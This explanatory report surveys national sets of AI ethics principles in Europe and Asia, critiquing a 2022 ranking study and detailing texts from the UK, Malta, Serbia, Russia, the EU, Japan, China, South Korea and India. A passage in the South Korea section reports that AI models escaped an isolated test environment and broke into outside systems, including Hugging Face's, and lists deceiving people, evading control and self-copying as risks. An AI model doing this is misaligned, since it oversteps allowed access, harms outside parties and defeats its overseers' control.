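Here n is the sample size, p is the proportion being estimated, and z depends on the confidence level. With n = 100, the cautious assumption that p = 0.5, and z = 1.65 for 90% confidence, the margin is 1.65 × 0.05 = 8.25%. They also report a margin of 8.91% for their 121 examples of implementation. The same formula gives this figure with n = 121 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

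Any 100 documents would have the same margin, even if they all came from one country, because the calculation doesn't depend on which documents are in the sample. The formula describes how far a percentage might differ from the true one by chance if researchers drew documents at random from a complete list, but no such list existed in 2022. Tidjon and Khomh say they "manually selected" the 100 sets "randomly", but they took them from 100 documents they had already chosen for reliability, recency and diversity.

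The formula cannot correct for texts the search missed, for instance because they were in another language. It also applies only to percentages, such as the share of sets that mention transparency, so it gives no margin of error for a total such as 167 or for the gap of one between Canada and Germany.

### Did anyone correct the figures?

These tables come from the preprint. The study later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, with "principle-implementation gap" in the title changed to "principle-to-practice gap". Polytechnique Montréal's catalogue record for the article, last modified in December 2025, lists no correction. The tables may have changed before publication, so anyone citing the figures should check the journal version and say which version they used.

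The replication data does not document any later corrections either. It is a single file, Polytechnique Montreal's *AI Ethics* (2022), labelled version 1.0 and dated 12 May 2022, when the article was still under submission. Université Laval's announcement of an online talk by Tidjon in March 2024, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2024), still uses the preprint's title.

### What can the study support?

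The study shows that organisations on several continents had written AI principles by 2022, and it has texts from Chile and Colombia, which Jobin and colleagues did not have. It is also useful for seeing which ideas recur in different places. The most reliable result of this kind is that Tidjon and Khomh found transparency in 26 of their 29 entries, all except the Netherlands, Chile and South Africa. Each place counts once, so long lists of principles and countries with many documents do not inflate the figure. However, the figure covers texts from many kinds of issuer, not only governments.

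Their broader list of 11 "global principles" is less secure. It consists of transparency, privacy, fairness, security, safety, responsibility, accountability, explainability, well-being, human rights and inclusiveness. They say transparency and several others appear on five continents, but then name all six, even though they found no transparency principle in their only African text. They also conclude that the OECD principles omit privacy, a conclusion that depends on reading only the headings.

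The study's examples of how principles are put into practice do not depend on the country totals. The 121 examples include 28 software tools, 26 guidelines, and 20 laws and regulations. Tidjon and Khomh found that most of the software dealt with fairness and bias, while a few tools helped explain a model's results or protect data. They found none for accountability or contestability, so a developer whose government had adopted those principles would have had little ready-made software for applying them.

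## Which European countries have published principles?

Malta and Serbia are the only European countries with a confirmed free-standing set of AI principles. The United Kingdom has a set inside a policy paper, so it belongs only in the broad count. Russia has a national code of ethics that state bodies helped write, but organisations adopt it by signing it, and it is doubtful that the government ever made it official.

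| Country | Text and issuer | Dates | Principles | Addressed to | Force and status in December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI*, by a government taskforce | Draft 9 August 2019, revised text later that year | Four: human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability | Designers and operators of AI | Soft law; current, with an update under way | Strict and broad |
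| Serbia | *Ethical Guidelines for Development, Implementation and Use of Robust and Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, by the government | Adopted 23 March 2023 | Four: explainability and verifiability; dignity; "do not harm"; fairness | Public authorities, companies, other organisations and individuals | Soft law; in force, with a binding AI law in preparation | Strict and broad |
| United Kingdom | *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Proposal July 2022, white paper 29 March 2023 | Five: fairness; safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; accountability and governance; contestability and redress | Regulators | Soft law; a former government's policy, present standing unclear | Broad |
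| Russia | National AI code of ethics, by the AI Alliance with state bodies | Signed 26 October 2021 | Six, listed below | Government, business and developers | Voluntary; still gaining signatories in 2025 | Neither |

Denmark and Norway probably belong in the broad count too, because Anand and Deng found principles in both countries' strategies, but someone would still have to check whether the relevant passages state norms or goals. Including the two countries would raise Europe's broad count from three to five.

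The governmental documents that Jobin and colleagues found for Germany, France, Italy and Finland all fail the five-part test. Lithuania's only entry in AlgorithmWatch's inventory is the one from Užupis. The Holy See's Rome Call for AI Ethics doesn't qualify either, because it is an appeal to the whole world, not a set of rules for Vatican City.

Most of these documents date from 2020 or earlier, so a later text could change the result. Hungary, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine have no confirmed set of principles, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a government may publish principles only in its own language or deep inside a strategy document.

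### The United Kingdom: principles for regulators

Not counting the House of Lords list of 2018, the British set begins with a July 2022 policy paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which left regulators to design the detailed rules. The five principles in the table come from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a March 2023 white paper (a statement of government policy) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, gives their exact names.

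The UK government decided against a new AI regulator. It asked existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission to work out what the principles mean in their own fields, according to its *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. *The UK Government publishes a White Paper about the future regulation* (Wilkins, 2023) also mentions Ofcom, the communications regulator.

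If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, the white paper gives the employer no new duty to be fair. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would consider what fairness requires in recruitment and apply its existing powers under equality law. An applicant who wanted to challenge a rejection would have to rely on that law, because the principle of "contestability and redress" creates no right to a hearing.

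The law firm White & Case says businesses benefit from dealing with regulators they already know, but that two regulators may interpret the same principle differently. A company that works in several sectors could then face several versions of "appropriate transparency". The government consulted on a legal duty for regulators to take account of the principles, which might have made them apply the principles more consistently. But White & Case describes the British approach as having no new explicit legal obligations.

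The British principles qualify, although it is debatable whether the white paper counts as a final text, since it invited comments. After the consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a response that dealt with "the revised cross-sectoral AI principles" and how to deliver the framework. By then the government was treating the principles as policy. They are addressed to regulators, but they still qualify because they are meant for every sector and not one branch of the state.

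The present status of the principles is harder to establish. A November 2024 copy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's web page has a banner attributing the paper to the Sunak government of 2022 to 2024. The banner does not withdraw the paper, but it is no evidence that later governments support the five principles, so citing them as current British policy would require a more recent statement.

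The government's older guidance for the public sector is also still online, though its content has not changed since 10 June 2019. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists four goals there for project teams: AI should be ethically permissible, fair and non-discriminatory, worthy of public trust, and justifiable. British civil servants therefore have two official lists to consult, while private companies have only the 2023 principles, which regulators apply.

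### Malta and Serbia: small states with their own sets

The Government of Malta commissioned a taskforce to draft a national AI strategy and asked the public to comment on its proposed ethical framework. The revised text, the Malta.AI Taskforce's *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI* (2019), is a separate document and presents the four principles as the government's own, so it qualifies for the strict count.

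The taskforce connected the principles to practical measures. Under the principle of human autonomy, for example, AI systems should not deceive or manipulate people without justification, and people should have meaningful oversight of AI's work. This leads to a requirement called "human agency", one of seven that developers can measure and evaluate. The taskforce then suggested 63 general controls for meeting the requirements, such as a stop button or a procedure for handing control back to a person. Others include appointing an ethics officer, taking out insurance against damage, and telling chatbot users that they are not talking to a human.

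The taskforce acknowledged that the principles leave open who decides when interference with a person's autonomy is justified, and how developers should define and measure fairness. It also warned that removing every bias may not produce a fair result, because this can remove information that matters to a prediction. It proposed that a wide group of people discuss such conflicts case by case.

Malta also planned a national ethics committee and a certification programme based largely on the framework. Developers and companies using AI could apply for accreditation to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body (Micallef Grimaud, Scicluna and Grima, 2026, *Malta*). The programme was voluntary, but it let companies have an outside body assess their systems, which most lists of principles do not offer.

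The same three lawyers list Malta's four principles as fairness, transparency, accountability and safety, but only fairness is a heading in the original text. That text puts accountability under fairness and safety under prevention of harm. A researcher who compared countries using the lawyers' summary would wrongly conclude that Malta had an accountability principle and no autonomy principle, so it is better to take the names from the issuer's own text.

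Malta may soon replace its list. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment* has five principles, in short:

- Diversity, equality and fairness.
- Accountability and legal liability.
- Transparency and human oversight.
- Safety.
- Privacy and data governance.

Privacy was one of the seven requirements in 2019 and would now become a principle. The consultation ran from 20 November 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to the Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects' *Realignment of the National AI Strategy* (2025). In August 2026, Micallef Grimaud and colleagues wrote that the strategy was still a proposal and that Malta was updating its voluntary framework to fit EU law. If the government adopted the new principles inside the strategy and withdrew the 2019 text, Malta would leave the strict count but stay in the broad one.

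Serbia's government approved its ethical guidelines for AI on 23 March 2023 through a formal decision called a Conclusion. Milenkovic, Vracar and Pesteric (2025) cite the decision as Official Gazette number 23/2023. The Government of Serbia's *Ethical guidelines for development, use of artificial intelligence adopted* describes the guidelines as a preventive mechanism and a way to verify that machine-learning systems meet ethical and security standards.

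Serbia's guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment for verification. *Serbia adopts ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by the law firm Schoenherr, explains that the guidelines add seven conditions to the four principles, each with a questionnaire and recommendations. Developers should preferably fill in the questionnaire while they are still planning a system. The guidelines also call for separate evaluation of high-risk systems, such as those that analyse genetic data or manage the water supply. *Ethical Guidelines for Development, Implementation and Use*, an entry in the repository of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, classifies the text as national, in force and not mandatory.

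Schoenherr writes that Serbia's guidelines rely largely on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. The EU's influence is at least as visible, because the seven conditions match the seven requirements of the EU's ethics guidelines almost item by item. Serbia wants to join the EU, so it had a reason to use the EU's list.

### Russia: a code that companies sign

The AI Alliance, whose members include the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, developed Russia's National Code of Ethics in the field of AI with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center. HSE University in Moscow supplied some of the experts. The companies signed the code on 26 October 2021 at a forum in Moscow. According to the AI Alliance, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko of the presidential administration attended.

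The law firm Hogan Lovells lists six principles, which apply only to civilian AI:

- Protecting human interests and rights comes first.
- People who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility.
- Humans always answer for the consequences of AI systems.
- People should use AI for its intended purpose and where it brings benefits.
- The development of AI matters more than the interests of competition.
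- Information about AI should be as transparent as possible.

The fifth principle has no equivalent in the Maltese, Serbian or British lists. It resembles industrial policy more than an ethical limit, since under it companies should put advancing the technology ahead of competing with each other.

The number of signatories to Russia's AI code of ethics has grown well beyond early expectations. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) predicted at least 100 companies by the end of 2021. By 18 September 2024 the code had 820 signatories, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*, but more than half of them (423) signed at a single technology congress. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* counts 27 foreign participants from 20 countries. Global Digital Forum's promotional article *From Principles to Practice* puts the total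 at over 900 by 2025, including federal and regional government bodies, and mentions AI ethics officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian model.

These figures show how widely the code has spread, but a mass signing is weak evidence that companies have changed what they do. Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, raised this problem on the day of the signing, telling TASS that companies and the government needed practical processes to follow the declaration.

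Neither count includes a code that the state supports but has not formally adopted. Some public bodies have signed Russia's code, but each signatory commits only itself. The government may have adopted the code later. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reported that it would become part of a federal AI project and of the country's strategy for the information society. If a government act incorporated the principles, Russia would qualify for the broad count from the date of that act.

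### Did the EU guidelines make national sets unnecessary?

The EU's best-known list is *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published on 8 April 2019. The European Commission set up the group, but its members were independent experts, so the text is neither a law nor a statement by the member states. Developers, companies and users apply it voluntarily, according to Ganado Advocates' *Building trust in artificial intelligence systems*.

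As the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises it, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part rests on the four principles that Malta later adopted. The experts then derived seven requirements:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can make their own decisions and supervise the system.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, resists attacks and has a fallback plan.
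3. **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and check data quality.
4. **Transparency:** people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
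7. **Accountability:** others can audit the system, and people harmed by it can obtain redress.

An EU government that needed only a list of norms could point to the EU text. Malta's own document added little new ethical content, because its taskforce kept the names of all four EU principles and adapted the seven requirements. Malta is also the only EU member with a confirmed place in the strict count, as one would expect if other members found the EU text sufficient.

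The EU guidelines did not commit any national government to act. A national text can, and the main additions in Malta's version were to assign the work to a Maltese authority, set up a committee and start a certification programme. Serbia had an even stronger reason to publish its own principles, since an EU text had no official standing there.

The timing probably mattered too. The Commission proposed a binding AI law in 2021, two years after the guidelines, which gave EU governments a good reason to wait instead of publishing voluntary principles they might soon have to revise. The small number of national sets could be due to the guidelines, the expected law or lack of interest, and the count alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

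A comparison of texts gives a little more evidence of a shared European approach. Ienca and Vayena found in 2020 that documents from member countries of the Council of Europe emphasised solidarity, trust and trustworthiness more than documents from elsewhere, but mentioned dignity and beneficence (doing good) less. The emphasis on trustworthiness might reflect the EU guidelines, which had appeared ten months earlier. But the Council of Europe then had 47 members, including Russia and the United Kingdom, and the sample covered guidance for companies, so the result is weak evidence about EU governments in particular.

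The guidelines largely removed the need for EU members to draft new principles, but each government still had to decide who should apply the existing ones and how.

### What the AI Act turned into law

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, is binding in every member state without having to be copied into national law. It regulates AI according to risk, banning some practices, setting strict rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and leaving most other systems alone. The guidelines' seven requirements were meant for AI in general, but the Act turns them into duties only for certain systems.

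| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest duties in the AI Act | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Ban on harmful manipulation; human oversight of high-risk systems | The ban does, the oversight duty does not |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | No |
| Privacy and data governance | Data rules for high-risk systems | No, but EU data protection law already covers personal data |
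| Transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling AI-generated content | Yes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Ban on social scoring; measures against bias in high-risk systems | The ban does, the other measures do not |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct counterpart among the main duties for high-risk systems | – |
| Accountability | Fines; records and conformity assessments for high-risk systems | Fines do, for rules already in force; the rest do not |

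The delay for high-risk systems comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports in its latest update.

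On 5 December 2026, these parts of the Act apply:

- **Prohibited practices.** Eight bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, a date that the Slovenian regulator gives in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.
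- **General-purpose models.** Developers of models such as those behind chatbots have had their own set of duties since August 2025.
- **Transparency.** Since August 2026, providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Certain providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the output as AI-generated.

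The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a Maltese employer that screens applicants with AI can find advice on human oversight in the 2019 framework, but the Act does not require such oversight. Data protection law already restricts the employer's use of fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

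The Act does not give each member state its own national principles, although some indexes credit members with EU law. Members' own laws on the subject mostly set out who enforces the Act. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, for example, began with voluntary certification, but Malta's regulations now let it inspect companies and impose fines.

Serbia, which is outside the EU, is preparing a similar change. *Srbija dobija zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, by NALED, a Serbian business association involved in the drafting, describes a bill with the EU's risk categories, a new AI agency and a register of high-risk systems. *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* (2026), an article in the Belgrade weekly Vreme, gives the end of the year as the expected date for the law and discusses how well rules copied from the EU would work in Serbia.

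## Which countries in East, South and South-East Asia have published principles?

Japan, China and South Korea each have a free-standing set of AI principles, so East Asia alone has more confirmed sets than Europe. India has principles inside a policy document and perhaps also a free-standing set. Six other governments in the region have published lists that probably qualify. The table marks these as provisional because the official texts still need to be checked against the five-part test.

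| Country | Text and issuer | Dates | Principles | Addressed to | Force and status in December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, by a council of ministers | Adopted 29 March 2019 | Seven: human-centric AI; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; innovation | Society as a whole | Soft law; later business guidelines build on it | Strict and broad |
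| China | *Governance Principles for New Generation AI*, by an expert committee of the science ministry | 17 June 2019; more detailed *Ethical Norms* 25 September 2021 | Eight: harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusion and sharing; respect for privacy; security and controllability; shared responsibility; open collaboration; agile governance | Everyone involved in AI | Soft law, alongside binding rules | Strict and broad |
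| South Korea | *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles*, by several ministries jointly | First set 23 December 2020; new draft 28 May 2026; adopted 24 August 2026 | Seven: human-centredness; privacy protection; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency | Suppliers, users, government and society | Soft law; current | Strict and broad |
| India | *India AI Governance Guidelines*, by the electronics and IT ministry | Earlier principles February 2021; guidelines 5 November 2025 | Seven: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; safety, resilience and sustainability | Government, companies and regulators | Soft law; current | Broad; strict if the 2021 text qualifies |
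| Singapore | *Model AI Governance Framework*, by the data protection regulator | January 2019, second edition January 2020 | Two: decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair; AI should be human-centric | Private organisations | Soft law; newer frameworks cover generative AI and AI agents | Strict and broad, provisional |
| Thailand | AI ethics guideline, by the digital economy ministry | 2021 | Six, on sustainable development; law and ethics; transparency and accountability; security and privacy; fairness; reliability | Public bodies, developers and users | Soft law | Strict and broad, provisional |
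| Indonesia | Circular on AI ethics, by the communications ministry | December 2023 | Nine, including inclusivity, humanity, security, transparency and intellectual property | Companies and operators of electronic systems | Soft law | Strict and broad, provisional |
| Malaysia | *National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics*, by the science ministry | September 2024 | Seven: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; human benefit and happiness | Users, policymakers and developers | Soft law | Strict and broad, provisional |
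| Vietnam | Principles for responsible AI research and development, by the science ministry | June 2024 | Nine, including controllability, safety and user support | Researchers and developers | Soft law, alongside a binding AI law | Broad, provisional |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Passed December 2025 | Seven, including human autonomy, transparency and accountability | Government | Law | Broad, provisional |

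Based on confirmed entries, the region has three countries in the strict count and four in the broad one. If India's 2021 text and every provisional entry also counted, the totals would be eight and ten. The table includes Taiwan because it has its own government and laws, but a survey of the 193 United Nations member states would leave it out.

### Japan: a draft for other countries, then a set of its own

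The July 2017 Japanese draft that appears in several surveys listed nine principles for AI developers, including transparency, controllability and user assistance. The communications ministry's experts wrote it for international discussion.

Japan's main set of principles is the Social Principles of March 2019, which cover much more than the conduct of developers. Under the education principle, for example, people should have the chance to learn enough about AI to use it properly, which is mainly a task for schools and the government.

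In April 2024 Japan's economy and communications ministries merged earlier guidance for developers and businesses into one document, the *AI Guidelines for Business*. It has ten principles and builds on the Social Principles without replacing them. Japan therefore has several official lists with different numbers of principles, and a survey that counts documents could easily count Japan three times.

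### China: from principles to administrative rules

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI. An interim goal was to have laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI by 2025. The first texts to follow came from outside the central government. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles, and an industry alliance published a pledge of self-discipline.

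The eight governance principles came a month later. The least familiar is "agile governance", the idea that officials should deal with problems promptly as they arise. Chinese legislation can take so long to pass that the technology may have changed by then. The principles also call for full respect for AI development in other countries.

An expert committee wrote China's principles, which makes China a weaker case than Japan, where ministers adopted the principles. China still qualifies because its science ministry set up the committee and released the principles as guidance for the whole country.

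The committee followed with its Ethical Norms in September 2021. They contain six basic norms, such as protecting privacy and strengthening responsibility, and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, research, supply or use AI. Suppliers, for instance, should prepare for emergencies.

After that, Chinese authorities turned some of the ideas into procedures. Under trial measures that took effect in December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI in ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. The committee has to approve a project before it starts. Some kinds of AI project also need a second review by outside experts:

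- Systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
- Algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.
- Highly autonomous decision-making systems in situations that put safety or health at risk.

In August 2025 China's industry ministry consulted on ethics rules specifically for AI. The internet regulator has made binding rules for particular uses. For example, it proposed in 2019 that online services label text written by AI, and labelling later became mandatory. Chinese developers therefore have to follow several sets of administrative rules, although none of the eight principles is itself enforceable.

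Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes the most recent Chinese text, which concerns other countries as much as China. The plan was released in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 under the "joint guidance" of the industry ministry and unnamed "relevant parties". It calls for countries to address ethics throughout the life of an AI system, prevent risks according to their severity and adopt flexible governance, all in light of their own conditions. The ministry also intends to cooperate with developing countries and to include the ethics of science and technology in China's education system.

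The action plan is a programme for international cooperation, and its issuer is unclear from Xinhua's report, so it belongs in neither count. But it shows that the industry ministry, which drafted the 2025 AI ethics rules, now also promotes Chinese ideas about AI ethics abroad.

### South Korea: standards, a law, then new principles

South Korea has completely replaced its first set of AI principles, which grew out of the national AI strategy of December 2019. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) formed a research group in April 2020, published a draft on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and presented the final standards to a presidential committee on 23 December.

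A news report from the time, *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, calls the draft the Korean government's first AI ethics standard. This is correct only if one excludes a 2007 draft robot ethics charter and the ministry's 2018 guidelines for the "intelligence information society", a subject broader than AI.

The 2020 text also has several English names. OECD.AI lists it as *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, the Asia Business Daily called it the "National AI Ethics Guidelines", and recent articles call it the "AI Ethics Standards". A survey that collects documents by title could count it as three texts.

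#### What changed between 2020 and 2026

| Level | December 2020 | May 2026 draft | August 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Human dignity; common good of society; use of technology for its proper purpose | Human dignity; common good of society; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; sustainability of humanity |
| Lower | Ten: human rights; privacy; diversity; no harm; public benefit; solidarity; data management; accountability; safety; transparency | Six: human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Seven: human-centredness; privacy protection; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

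The Korean government called the upper level "principles" in 2020 and "values" in 2026. The number of principles therefore rose from three to seven if we count the items with that label, but fell from ten to seven if we count the lower level in both years.

The ministry began the revision in December 2025 with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government research body. A committee of nine discussed the direction and a working group of eight wrote the text. The ministry planned to have a draft by mid-April and a final text by June, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry launches advisory panel to draft AI ethics principles*. The draft did not appear until 28 May.

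One reason for the revision was that Korean ministries and agencies had been issuing their own guidelines, and it was no longer clear how these related to each other, as Digital Today reported in May. For example, the national standards agency, which belongs to a different ministry, had published its own checklist of ten qualities, including convenience and harmlessness (The Korea Times, *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist*, 2024). Companies that wanted to follow official advice therefore had two Korean lists, each with ten items.

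#### 116 comments and the return of accountability

The public could comment on the May draft until 8 July. The ministry received 116 written comments and presented a second draft on 14 August, with accountability as a separate principle (Choi, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질*, 2026). Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) gives a total of 153 opinions for the whole process, which presumably includes the 116.

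Accountability was the eighth of the ten requirements in 2020. The May draft dropped the heading, and the consultation restored it. In 2020 the government wanted developers, providers and users to settle who was responsible for what. The 2026 principle is more demanding because it adds that people who suffer harm should receive effective redress, and that organisations with more AI capability and resources should bear more responsibility.

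At a public forum on the second draft, civil society groups and companies wanted different things. Kim (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개*, describes their main requests:

- Hong Yoon-hee, who heads a disability rights group, said the draft did more than before to treat disabled people as citizens with rights. But she thought "inclusiveness" could sound like a favour to minorities and preferred "accessibility".
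- Lee Ji-eun of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted people affected by AI to be told about it, take part in decisions and be able to object. She also called for independent audits inside companies.
- Kim Kyung-hoon of the internet company Kakao welcomed a national standard but urged caution about disclosing training data, which could affect copyright and trade secrets.
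- Kim Hyun-ju of the AI and software industry association asked for a detailed guide and an online advice service, because small companies rarely have staff who specialise in AI ethics.

The final text keeps the word "inclusiveness", although it also calls for equal access to AI and participation by everyone with a stake in it. The transparency statements do not mention training data. It is hard to tell how much the forum influenced the final text, which is dated 21 August. That was only a week after the forum, which left little time for major changes.

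That date also differs slightly from the date of adoption. The ministry announced on 24 August that a meeting of science ministers had approved the principles, and Kim's *정부, AI 산업·일상 확산 속도* (2026) says the meeting was held in writing that day. The 24th is therefore the better date to record for adoption.

#### How the new principles work

The *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles* (2026) apply to every part of society. Each principle has two or three statements, 20 in all, and an annex sets out what role each statement gives to suppliers, users, and government and society. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, counted 126 of these roles in its summary: 41 for suppliers, 36 for users and 49 for government and society.

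One statement under human-centredness, for example, warns against relying too much on AI. Suppliers should check whether a service's design encourages people to depend on it, users should review the output before acting on it, and the government should teach people what AI can and cannot do. A company that uses a chatbot for office work counts as a user, so the principles apply to many organisations that have never developed AI.

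The principles can conflict. Showing how a system makes decisions may make it more transparent, for instance, but also easier to attack. The government deliberately did not rank the principles and recommends that the people involved look for a balance in each case. The 2020 standards took the same approach.

The biggest change is in the risks the government considered. An appendix to the 2020 standards states that they do not assume "strong AI", meaning self-aware AI that can really think and act. The 2026 text's explanation of the safety principle mentions AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself, though the text does not discuss machine consciousness either. Under reliability, it states that AI should stay within its intended purpose and permissions.

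According to PyTorchKR, the government's presentation cited Anthropic's April 2026 decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. It also cited incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

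The two companies published their reports on these break-ins in late July, between the first and second Korean drafts, when reliability also became a separate principle. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, because the May draft already had trustworthiness as one of its three values.

#### Are the principles too weak and too vague?

On the day of the announcement, experts said the principles had no legal force and lacked specific standards, according to *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026). Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, called them a declaration of values and said "there are no sanctions for not following them". An unnamed industry official said the practical effect would be small because AI companies have to do what the principles describe anyway.

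The first criticism is accurate, but the government never meant the principles to be enforceable. An official at the August forum called the law a "hard norm" and the principles a "soft norm". In an earlier version of the article, *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin warned that treating the principles as too prescriptive could make them less useful, because ethical questions vary so much between services and industries. He wanted companies and industries to write more concrete codes.

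The list of 126 roles is more detailed than what most governments provide, but many of the roles have no measurable content, so the complaint about vagueness is partly right. For example, suppliers should set a minimum level of performance that suits their system's purpose, but the list gives no figure or test method for any purpose. The ministry planned to publish a guide with real cases in the second half of 2026, along with checklists for companies and teaching materials.

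Some Korean institutions have started to add detail to the national principles. *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시* (Park, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the National Research Foundation, which funds Korean research, adopted seven principles for its own administrative work. They follow the three national values and draw on the seven national principles. The government wants the system to develop this way, but each new document is another that a careless survey could count as a national set.

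#### Where the AI Basic Act comes in

South Korea also has a binding AI law, which most Korean sources call the AI Basic Act. The Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later, according to the translation in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, reports a one-year grace period.

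Article 27 of the Act, which deals with ethics principles, is the legal basis for the 2026 text. The Act allows the government to set principles on safety, reliability and accessibility, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Article 28 provides for private ethics committees, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. The principles themselves are not binding, and the government states that they neither replace the law nor create new duties.

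South Korea's Act has special rules for "high-impact AI", which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring, lending and the assessment of school pupils. If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, for example, applicants should receive a clear explanation of the main criteria behind the result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible, according to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese summary from the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal. The principles add that the bank should look for bias and give people who are harmed a quick way to seek redress.

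The principles matter more for issues the Act barely covers. For example, if adults rely so heavily on a chatbot that they stop making their own decisions, this would not normally fall under hiring, lending or any other high-impact area. The principle on human-centredness does cover it, but nobody can enforce that principle.

Unlike the EU, South Korea based a new set of voluntary principles on its AI law, so binding rules did not make the principles obsolete.

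### India: from no agreed set to two lists

India published a discussion paper in 2018, but two years later it still had no agreed set of AI principles, while China and the EU each had one.

In February 2021, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published *Principles for Responsible AI*. It has seven principles: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and positive human values. NITI Aayog presented the text as an "approach document", a proposal for how India should proceed. India belongs in the strict count only if publishing such a proposal amounts to formal adoption.

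The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 are a clearer statement of policy because a ministry issued them. They are based on seven "sutras" (Sanskrit for short rules) that a Reserve Bank of India committee first wrote for the financial sector. They also contain recommendations and an action plan, so they resemble the British white paper and belong in the broad count.

The two Indian lists are the same length but differ in emphasis. The later list no longer has privacy in a heading, and it includes a new principle, "innovation over restraint", under which responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal.

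The new wording fits India's general policy. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes that policy as putting innovation first and relying on self-regulation and voluntary disclosure. India was still setting up an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute when the report was written, so the guidelines had a clear text before the institutions behind them were fully working.

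In their 2022 ranking, Tidjon and Khomh credited India with five principles. The 2021 list has seven, so they must have used another document or counted differently.

### The ASEAN guide and the countries behind it

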